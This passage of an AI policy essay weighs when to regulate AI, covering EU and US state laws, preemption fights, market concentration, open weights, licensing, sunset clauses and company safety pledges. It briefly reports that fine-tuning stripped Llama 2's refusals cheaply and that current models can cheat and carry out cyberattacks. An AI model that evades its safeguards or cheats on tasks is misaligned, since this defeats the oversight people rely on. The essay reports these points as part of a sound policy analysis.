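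|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 12 | 13 | 0.48 |
| Rule easier to repeal (r = 0.1) | 4 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Industry easier to correct (q = 0.1) | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Much worse lasting harm (P = 200) | 12 | 103 | 0.10 |
| Much worse lasting harm and a much costlier lasting rule (P = B = 200) | 102 | 103 | 0.50 |

Making a rule easier to repeal halves the threshold, so a government can justify acting on weaker evidence if the rule includes a provision such as a sunset clause. Keeping the industry easy to correct, for instance by blocking mergers, raises the threshold and strengthens the case for waiting. There are too few historical cases to estimate r or q, although evidence from close referendums suggests that r is high for ordinary laws.

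Raising P to 200 lowers the threshold to about 0.10, which is the usual argument for acting early against a possible catastrophe. But this depends on B staying small, as the last row shows. A strict rule that permanently blocked a very valuable technology could also cause an extremely large loss, and if B rises as much as P, the threshold returns to about one half. People who expect AI to be both very dangerous and very beneficial therefore can't settle the timing from the size of the danger alone. They also need a reason to think that a mistaken rule would be easier to undo or would do less harm.

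### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats p as fixed and assumes that the government will discover either mistake later. But p can change as people learn about the technology, and the government's choice affects how much they learn. If a strict rule keeps a technology out of use, people may never find out that it was safe. Callander and Li point out that nobody sees the benefits of innovations that never reach the market, whereas the harm from a bad approval is visible. So r is probably higher for a ban than for a rule that lets people keep using the technology.

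*The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues informally for holding off on AI bills. It treats waiting as a real option, a term from finance for a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. This fairly describes the benefit of waiting. But the option is worth much less if the industry may be able to block a rule later, and legislators keep a similar option if they pass an early rule that they can easily repeal.

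The example also allows only a strict rule or no rule. Suppose a partial rule causes a loss of 1.5 if it was unnecessary and leaves 5 of the 13 units of harm if a strict rule was needed. With the starting values, the partial rule is the best of the three choices when p is between about 0.16 and 0.68. Someone who argues only about whether to act or wait could therefore miss the best choice for more than half the possible values of p.

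Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule. A regulator either allows release at once or first requires a trial with a limited group and uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. They prefer this to a tax because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot observe developers' beliefs and so cannot set the right tax. They cite as an example Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026. Trials help less when a harm appears only after most people use a product.

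*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers developers' liability for harm together with the timing of release. The best choice can be to withhold a system, release it in stages or release it immediately, depending on the circumstances.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. They assume that deployment is irreversible and that the firm is more willing to take risks than society. They prove that a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result when it does not know what the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. If the firm chooses to go slower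 than the cap, its caution also benefits society. But the regulator has to be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and Callander's argument implies that this may get harder as the industry grows.

Finally, the example ignores the effect of a rule on the industry itself. A rule may entrench established firms even when it is needed, as the GDPR seems to have done for large advertising vendors. If this adds a cost E whether or not the rule was needed, E goes on top of the fraction but not underneath:

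p > (C + rB + E) / (C + rB + D + qP)

Setting E to 3 and leaving everything else at its starting value raises the threshold from 0.48 to 0.60. Even 0.60 is probably too low, because firms that benefit from a rule will also fight its repeal, which raises r.

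## How fixed AI's rules and market structure are now

Much of the worked example depended on r, the chance that nobody can repeal a mistaken rule, and q, the chance that an industry can block a needed one. Nobody has measured either for artificial intelligence, though legislators in Europe and the United States have already rewritten several AI laws, which is some evidence about r. Governments have hardly tried to restructure the AI industry, so the evidence about q is less direct and comes mainly from market shares and political spending.

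### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and both industry and national governments complained.

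On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices.

Eight months from proposal to law is fast for the EU, which took about three years over gene-edited plants. Industry and national governments wanted the same thing, and moving a date does not require agreement on what a rule should say. Lawmakers were less willing to change the rules' content. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had themselves judged to fall outside the high-risk category, but Parliament and the national governments kept the requirement and only simplified it. They did weaken the duty to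 train staff in using AI, and they moved most machinery out of the high-risk rules.

The duties on general-purpose models, which cover the most advanced systems, stayed on schedule. The National Law Review says it would be a mistake to read the amendment as a broad pause.

The missing standards were a recognised problem by 2025, so the correction took about a year. Its direct cost was low, although companies that had prepared on time paid for work their rivals could put off, and job applicants and borrowers must wait 16 months longer for protection. It is too early to judge whether the correction is complete. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, the same problem will return, and companies that have seen one deadline move may count on another delay.

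### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system predictably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

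The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had no such ban. Around the new year, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, filled the social network X with sexualised images of real women. The European Parliament added a ban in the amendments it adopted on 26 March 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban applied from 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal and more than seven years after an app called DeepNude first drew wide attention to the problem in 2019.

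Like the steamboat acts, this is one of the few cases in which legislators tightened a rule because of a new harm. But European regulators cannot reach the people they regulate as easily as the steamboat inspectors could. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. A fine based on turnover deters a company with European customers and offices much more than it deters an anonymous website operator.

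### State laws in America

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the states have made most of the rules. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the state enacted a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

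New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, with a maximum fine of $3 million. In 2026 Illinois legislators borrowed from both laws and added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously and was awaiting the governor's signature in June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

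California's text has become a template for other states. Kobayashi and Ribstein found that the first version of a company law provision had no such advantage, but a company that must already obey one state's safety law has a strong reason to want the next state's law to match it.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its AI law before the original duties applied to anyone. The 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations, and legislators postponed it in 2025. Then xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign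 group, as saying the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

| Rule | Adopted | Change so far | In effect when changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | 2024 | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | No |
| EU list of banned uses | 2024 | Nudification ban added | Yes |
| EU duty to train staff | 2024 | Weakened | Yes |
| Colorado AI Act | 2024 | Postponed, then replaced | No |
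| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Rewritten to resemble California's | No |
| California frontier law | 2025 | None | In effect since January 2026 |

Legislators made the largest cuts to rules that had not yet taken effect. Coate and Morris's theory predicts this, because people defend a policy after they have invested in it, and nobody had yet built a business around Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk duties. By 2028 thousands of European companies will have paid for compliance, and auditors and consultants will earn their living from it. Changing the rules may then be harder, so r will probably be higher for a mature AI law than the record so far suggests.

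In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues against any law written for a single technology. He expects such laws to favour the established companies that help to shape them, and to become fixed as agencies find them too troublesome to update. He would rely instead on general law about fraud, injury and contract, which judges can extend case by case. AI law has not become fixed yet, but it is too new for that to count against his prediction. His point about established companies is weaker for California's law, which exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. As the Grindr case shows, relying on the courts also means that someone has to suffer the harm first, and then find a defendant whom the law allows them to sue.

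### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass similar language in November. That effort also failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

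The White House then asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. Reports differ on whether the order led to a lawsuit. Broadband Breakfast mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's act, but a month after the act was replaced, ABC News reported that the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state.

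Congress has since moved towards a narrower bill. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Prominent members of both parties attacked it. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois measures.

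The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and lapses when this Congress ends in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing it so that federal law would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. States could then correct a federal rule that was too weak, but not one that was too strict.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the variety of state laws.

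State AI laws have withstood opposition from the industry and the president because overriding them takes an act of Congress, and Congress seldom agrees on one. Usually, though, the need for many bodies to agree protects established industries from new rules. Deadlock in Congress would also make it hard to remove a state law that turned out to be harmful, except in the state that passed it.

The states' defenders now include Republican legislators as well as campaign groups. The states can also act in other ways, such as lawsuits. On 15 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

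### Chips, cloud computing and the cost of entry

AI companies depend on a few suppliers. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, accounted for much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. To print the finest circuits, it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group.

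The same companies own parts of the model developers. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. Amazon and Google both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing from them. Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A company that has invested in a rival has less reason to compete with it, much as Apple had less reason to build a search engine while Google was paying it.

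Epoch AI found that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The buildings and chips cost far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a data centre using one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion.

Two newcomers have nevertheless joined the leading developers. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its Grok 3 briefly led a major public ranking in February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, although that figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Both had rich backers, Musk and his investors for xAI and a hedge fund for DeepSeek. They resemble TikTok, whose owner was already large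 in China, much more than they do the independents who opened telephone exchanges in American farming towns.

### Changing leaders in a concentrated market

Models lose the lead quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of its first year. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the top place changed hands at least six times among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ranking is imperfect, since researchers found in 2025 that large companies had privately tested many versions and published only the best scores. But that alone probably doesn't explain so many changes of leader, since all the large companies could do the same.

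Business spending on models also moved quickly. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated these shares of what companies pay for access to language models:

| Supplier | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

OpenAI lost its lead within two years, whereas at the turnover rate in Sutton's Japanese industries, half the leaders would still be ahead after about 37 years. Yet the three companies' combined share rose by 19 points. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic looking strong, but the total does not depend on how the three companies divide it.

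The shift did not come mainly from customers switching suppliers. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 per cent of companies had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. New spending can change market shares quickly while the market is growing, but existing customers' reluctance to switch will matter more once growth slows.

That reluctance can affect safety as well as prices. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a developer that sells AI to a business. The developer decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and a regulator can punish it only if somebody finds evidence. The business can look for evidence, but this is worth less to it when changing supplier is expensive, because it cannot credibly threaten to leave. In the model, the share of its losses that it can hope to recover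 is

δ / (1 + s)

where δ is the share it could recover with no switching cost and s is that cost. As s rises, the business monitors less, the developer faces less risk of punishment, and it spends less on safety. It still publishes the documents that buyers require.

In their numerical example, the chance of harm starts at 60 per cent. With s at 9, the developer's precautions cut it to 37 per cent. Reducing s to 1, for instance through common standards that make it easier to change models, cuts it to 27 per cent. Adding strong independent audits cuts it to zero. Their formula also gives zero with the same audits when s stays at 9, so portability adds nothing in this example once those audits are in place. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that auditors cannot be fooled or captured, which the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission makes doubtful. But the example suggests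 that a government unable to loosen a concentrated market could still reduce some of the harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the strongest source of competition. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The real gap is probably longer because companies limit access to some of their best systems, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Mythos to a limited group. Still, customers who dislike the leading companies' prices or terms can use a fairly recent model without those companies' permission, an option that telephone users did not have in 1920.

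### The industry's political spending

AI companies began spending heavily on politics before most of them had made a profit. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour a single, light national standard. Meta committed $65 million to its own committees, mostly for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

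So far this money has not bought an override of state laws. The industry is divided, and some people in both parties distrust it. Smith says AI was rarely the main issue in the November campaigns, which could help the industry, since organised interests tend to do best when voters are focused on other issues. But investors did not treat the industry's position as secure. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, although other worries may have contributed.

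In Callander's race between learning and lobbying, the AI industry has therefore begun to spend on lobbying but has not yet won. The time to correction can't yet be measured because there is no widely accepted fault in the industry's structure to measure it from. People complain about Nvidia's market share, the cloud companies' investments and the leading developers, but they disagree about which of these, if any, a government should undo.

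### Weights that nobody can recall

An arrangement can also persist when no law or company protects it. Training a model sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, change it and pass it on without contacting the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta demanded that websites remove copies, but by then people all over the world had downloaded them.

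A model's safeguards may not last once its weights are published. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the largest chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, which largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests without much loss of general ability. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs on its own computers can fix it quickly. If the weights are published, the developer can only release a better version and hope that people use it.

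A new law on model weights would not protect anyone from copies that already exist. Most of the historical cases have no equivalent problem. Radio interference stops when a station stops transmitting. Crews can move rails, a regulator can cancel a freight rate, and a court can order a company to sell Instagram, though this may be expensive. No law could reverse the deaths from steamboat explosions, but better boilers protected later passengers.

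Genetically engineered organisms are the closest comparison to AI model weights, because they reproduce. A herbicide-tolerant grass spread from test fields in Oregon in 2003, and people were still finding it in the wild more than a decade later. But inspectors could look for the plants, and farmers could dig them up. Copies of a model's weights are perfect and fit on a few drives that are easy to hide, so nobody can be sure of having found them all.

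Releasing weights is also faster than making law. If open-weight models are three months behind closed ones, a government that sees a dangerous ability appear in a closed model has about three months before anyone can download something similar. The EU took eight months to postpone a deadline, even though few people wanted to keep it. A national law would bind only developers within its reach, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

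In the worked example, permanent release means setting q to 1, since no later rule can remove the harm. With the other starting values unchanged, the loss from waiting wrongly rises from 13 to 23, and the probability of needing a rule at which acting now is justified falls from 0.48 to 0.34 (12 ÷ 35). The change would be much larger if the lasting harm P were larger, as it would be for a model that helped someone spread a disease. Engineers can end a power cut caused by an AI-assisted attack by restoring the supply, but there is no comparable way to reverse an epidemic.

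One argument against restricting model weights is that most published models so far have added little to what a determined criminal could already do. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. Old models also matter less as better ones appear, and defenders can use the same weights to find and fix weaknesses. These are good reasons to doubt that any particular release has been a disaster. They are weaker support for a general policy of leaving weights unrestricted, because a review has to find a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

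Restrictions would also weaken the competition that keeps the AI market open to change. A rule against publishing advanced weights would protect companies that sell access to closed models, giving them a reason to defend it long after the danger had passed. But mistakenly withholding weights is easier to undo in one respect than mistakenly publishing them, since a developer can still publish them later.

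## When and how to introduce AI safety rules

A government has several options between a strict AI law and none at all. In rough order of increasing commitment, it can require disclosure from developers, train its own experts, write rules that take effect only if a warning sign appears, license models, or restrict what the largest companies own and do. The weaker options are usually easier to undo, but they leave more work for later, when the industry may be able to block it.

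### Disclosure duties

Most AI safety laws so far, including California's, mainly require developers to disclose information. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes between publishing information and reporting it confidentially to a regulator. Outside researchers can check published documents, while a regulator can receive details that would help criminals or competitors if they became public. Reporting can take very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have had about five companies each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

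Employees are another source of information. California's frontier law protects whistleblowers only if their job involves managing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock support a Senate bill that would also protect people who report a serious danger when their company has broken no law. They give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

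Disclosure leaves almost every later choice open, but on its own it may prevent very little. The American drug law of 1906 required truthful labels, but in 1937 a company still sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. The company's legal offence was calling the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. Disclosure can also help companies collude. The railway rates that Congress made public in 1887 helped members of a cartel catch each other giving secret discounts.

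Free-market writers object less to disclosure rules than to stronger measures. In Reason, Matthew Mittelsteadt called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go", while Neil Chilson criticised state proposals that add audits, liability and criminal penalties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now thinks disclosure does not go far enough. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that measures meant to keep options open "are not enough", although Anthropic had campaigned for them when nothing else seemed possible.

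### Expertise and legal authority first

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend as much as they usefully can on developing the ability to write good ones. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that a technology with military uses will eventually need some state oversight. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger will start too late.

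They want Congress to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, in law and give it more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times its funding. They also suggest a reserve of private experts for emergencies, and security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights. They say agencies should decide which models a law covers. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, a threshold that DeepSeek's cheap model made look obsolete within months. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change it.

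The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA support this approach, because NIH had both scientists who could judge new evidence and a procedure for acting on it. The steamboat act of 1838 shows that staffing can be a problem, because most people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building steamboats. Most people who understand advanced AI likewise work for its developers, and some earn many times a government salary.

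Winter and Bullock say that even a 5 per cent chance of a useful result justifies the money. This holds only if failure does no harm in the other 95 per cent of cases, and the Interstate Commerce Commission shows that an agency can do harm for decades. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can supervise agencies, and they deliberately leave out new emergency powers, which a government could use against its critics.

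That caution leaves a gap in the plan. They reassure readers that their proposals "aren't weighty substantive authorities", meaning that most of them give officials information and staff but no power to stop anything. In the threshold formula, better information improves the estimate of p, the chance that a strict rule is needed, but does little to lower q, the chance that the industry can block the rule. Callander's race between learning and lobbying would continue, because a government that understood the problem better would still need the votes to pass the rule.

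### Rules that wait for a trigger

A trigger-based rule gives officials that power in advance. For example, a law could let an agency hold back any model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen. Developers whose models don't give that much help would carry on as before. Such a law may also be easier to pass while no company expects its models to meet the condition.

Dormant rules are vulnerable, though, because legislators have cut AI rules most deeply before they took effect. A trigger-based rule might stay dormant for years and lose support as the industry approaches the trigger. Such a rule also requires someone to foresee the danger well enough to describe it, and to measure it reliably when developers may be running the tests.

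Britain tried something similar with its railways. The Railway Regulation Act of 1844 covered lines authorised from that year onwards. After 21 years the government could revise a line's charges if its profits had reached 10 per cent of its capital. The government could also buy the line for 25 times its average annual profit. But railway companies had lobbied against the bill, and under the final act the government could use neither power until Parliament passed another law.

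The state could exercise its first options to buy railways from 1865. In 1867 a royal commission advised against buying them, though one member, the postal reformer Rowland Hill, dissented. By then companies had merged newer lines with main lines authorised before 1844, which the options did not cover. The state never used the options, and nationalised the railways in 1948 under a different law.

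The government could use the 1844 option only after a second vote in Parliament, so it added little to what Parliament could already do, except a price fixed in advance. The same act required railways to run at least one cheap train a day, with covered carriages, at a penny a mile. That duty needed no further vote, and the railways ran the trains.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it releases a model, or even before it trains one. Licensing is the surest way to prevent irreversible harm, such as the publication of dangerous weights. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons, and for government power to block models that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

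The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that approval would create long queues and put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. He considers advanced AI "too powerful to centralize" (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's plan a route to regulatory capture, comparing it to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out cheaper generics.

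Fortune's own reply is that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow many rules. The comparison is useful mainly because restaurant permits go to anyone who meets the standard. American truckers' certificates became valuable enough to fight for because newcomers also had to prove a public need for their service. A licence available for every safe model should create fewer holders who fight to preserve the licensing system.

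Cost could still keep out small developers. Nobody knows what approval of an AI model would cost, but the seed industry estimated the cost of the regulatory work for a new engineered trait at $43 million in 2022. A similar sum would add about 4 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would be nearly eight times what DeepSeek reported spending on the final training run of its V3 model.

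The default when officials fail to decide matters as much. European farmers cannot plant a new engineered crop until the EU approves it, so deadlock has worked as a ban. In the United States, a company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration stops it. A similar deadline for AI models would prevent endless queues, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the regulator is short of staff.

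### Restricting the largest companies

Some proposals deal with AI companies rather than their models. In the Brookings article on the 1996 Telecommunications Act, Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, proposes two steps. Companies that control computing power, leading models or default placements would first have to supply them to others, including competitors, on fair terms. Regulators would then audit safety and enforce civil rights and consumer law. Wheeler expects profits to move from models to the applications built on them, where model owners will be tempted to exclude rivals.

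The Computer Inquiries are an encouraging precedent for the first step, but the leasing rules of the 1996 act are a discouraging one because local companies gradually weakened them in court.

Wheeler says the second step is impossible without the first. This seems wrong, because officials can inspect a system that competitors cannot use, as bank supervisors do. Equal access could conflict with safety when a developer has good reason to limit who can use a model. Wheeler makes an exception for safety, but companies could abuse it. For example, AT&T said it was protecting its network when it banned other firms' equipment.

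Callander's idea of separating the industry, so that no firm combines great wealth with popular support, would commit a government further. It could preserve the chance to regulate later by keeping q low. Acting early would also be easier, because blocking an acquisition takes much less effort than undoing one, as the FTC found with Instagram. But the leaders in AI still change quickly, and a structure imposed now might suit a market that will soon disappear. Having more companies could also speed up the race, leaving less time for safety work.

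### The cases for strict rules and for none

Advocates of strict rules now think a dangerous system could arrive before a cautious government finishes preparing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Meeting these conditions would end the rule, whereas a trigger usually starts one.

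In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so the speed gained by dropping the rules would give only a brief lead. It would also help other countries' criminals and enemies to acquire dangerous tools. He also argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty.

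His point about short leads is stronger, but it also shows the limits of a national rule, since developers elsewhere would soon have the abilities it restricted. His evidence on innovation is weaker, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and the studies of the GDPR found that it reduced the number of new apps. Winter and Bullock add that AI might prevent a pandemic or a war as well as cause one, so a possible catastrophe does not settle the matter. Nor did it in the worked example when the lasting damage from a mistaken rule rose as much as the harm the rule might prevent.

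Adam Thierer, who blamed government for the telephone monopoly, is a leading advocate of leaving the market alone. Winter and Bullock describe his idea of "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing law and helps industry write voluntary standards. Nuclear power may be the strongest evidence for this position. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulation arguably made it too expensive, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

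They reply that nobody wants an unregulated private market in nuclear weapons. People who would leave AI entirely to the market usually assume, often without saying so, that AI will never become as dangerous. Leaving the market alone can also require a law, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock thought it would probably not have repealed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

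### Expiry dates

Some of the disagreement would matter less if a mistaken rule ended by itself. Sunset clauses promise this, but few AI laws have them. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that many state AI laws lack sunset clauses and collect too little data to show whether they work. The American record is mixed:

| Provision | Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 | 2001 | Repeatedly extended, made permanent in 2016 |
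| 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 | End of 2005 | 14 made permanent in 2006 |
| Power to collect business records, including Americans' telephone records in bulk | June 2015 | Renewed without bulk collection |
| Security rules for chemical plants, from 2007 | July 2023 | Lapsed |
| FCC power to auction spectrum | March 2023 | Lapsed, restored in 2025 |

Congress intended the Internet Tax Freedom Act to protect a young industry for three years by stopping states from imposing new taxes on internet access. The Act lapsed for 13 months from November 2003, and Congress then renewed it retroactively. By 2016 the industry was no longer young, but this permissive rule had gained more beneficiaries. Internet providers and their customers were used to untaxed service, and letting the law expire would have looked like a tax rise.

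An expiry date worked better for surveillance law. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The legal power behind the programme was due to expire in June 2015, so two years after the revelations its supporters had to accept changes to keep the rest. The fixed date forced a vote, but the scandal probably mattered just as much, because it had organised the opponents.

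The chemical plant rules show the danger of letting safety laws expire, which is that opponents can end them by blocking renewal, without needing a majority for repeal. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules, but the Senate did not act in time after one senator objected to a quick vote. Inspectors lost their authority over more than 3,000 sites, and two years later Congress had still not restored it.

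The broadest evidence on expiry dates comes from American states, which began in 1976 to pass laws that would abolish agencies unless legislators renewed them. In 1982 the campaign group Common Cause, which had promoted these laws, counted about 1,500 reviews. Roughly one in five ended in abolition and a third in changes. Most of the abolished bodies were minor. By 1990 about a dozen of the 36 states with such laws had repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work. Expiry dates do sometimes remove things, but it is unclear from these counts how many of the same agencies legislators would have abolished or changed anyway.

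When a rule has rich beneficiaries, a sunset clause therefore lowers r, the chance that a mistaken rule can't be repealed, by less than it seems to. It could also let a needed rule lapse by accident. A compulsory review by an agency that can amend the rule avoids this, but it depends on the agency wanting to make changes.

### Promises by the companies

Companies can adopt safety rules without waiting for a law, but they can also abandon those rules on their own. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a trigger-based rule, promising to pause training if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, less than three years later, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful company stopped while others continued. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023.

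In September, Amodei (2026) returned to the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Current models can cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of a delay depends on whether researchers have something useful to study in the meantime. This fits Gans's argument that people learn about a technology's harms by using it.

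Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like its employees have, and Amodei wants governments to require its competitors to do the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down.

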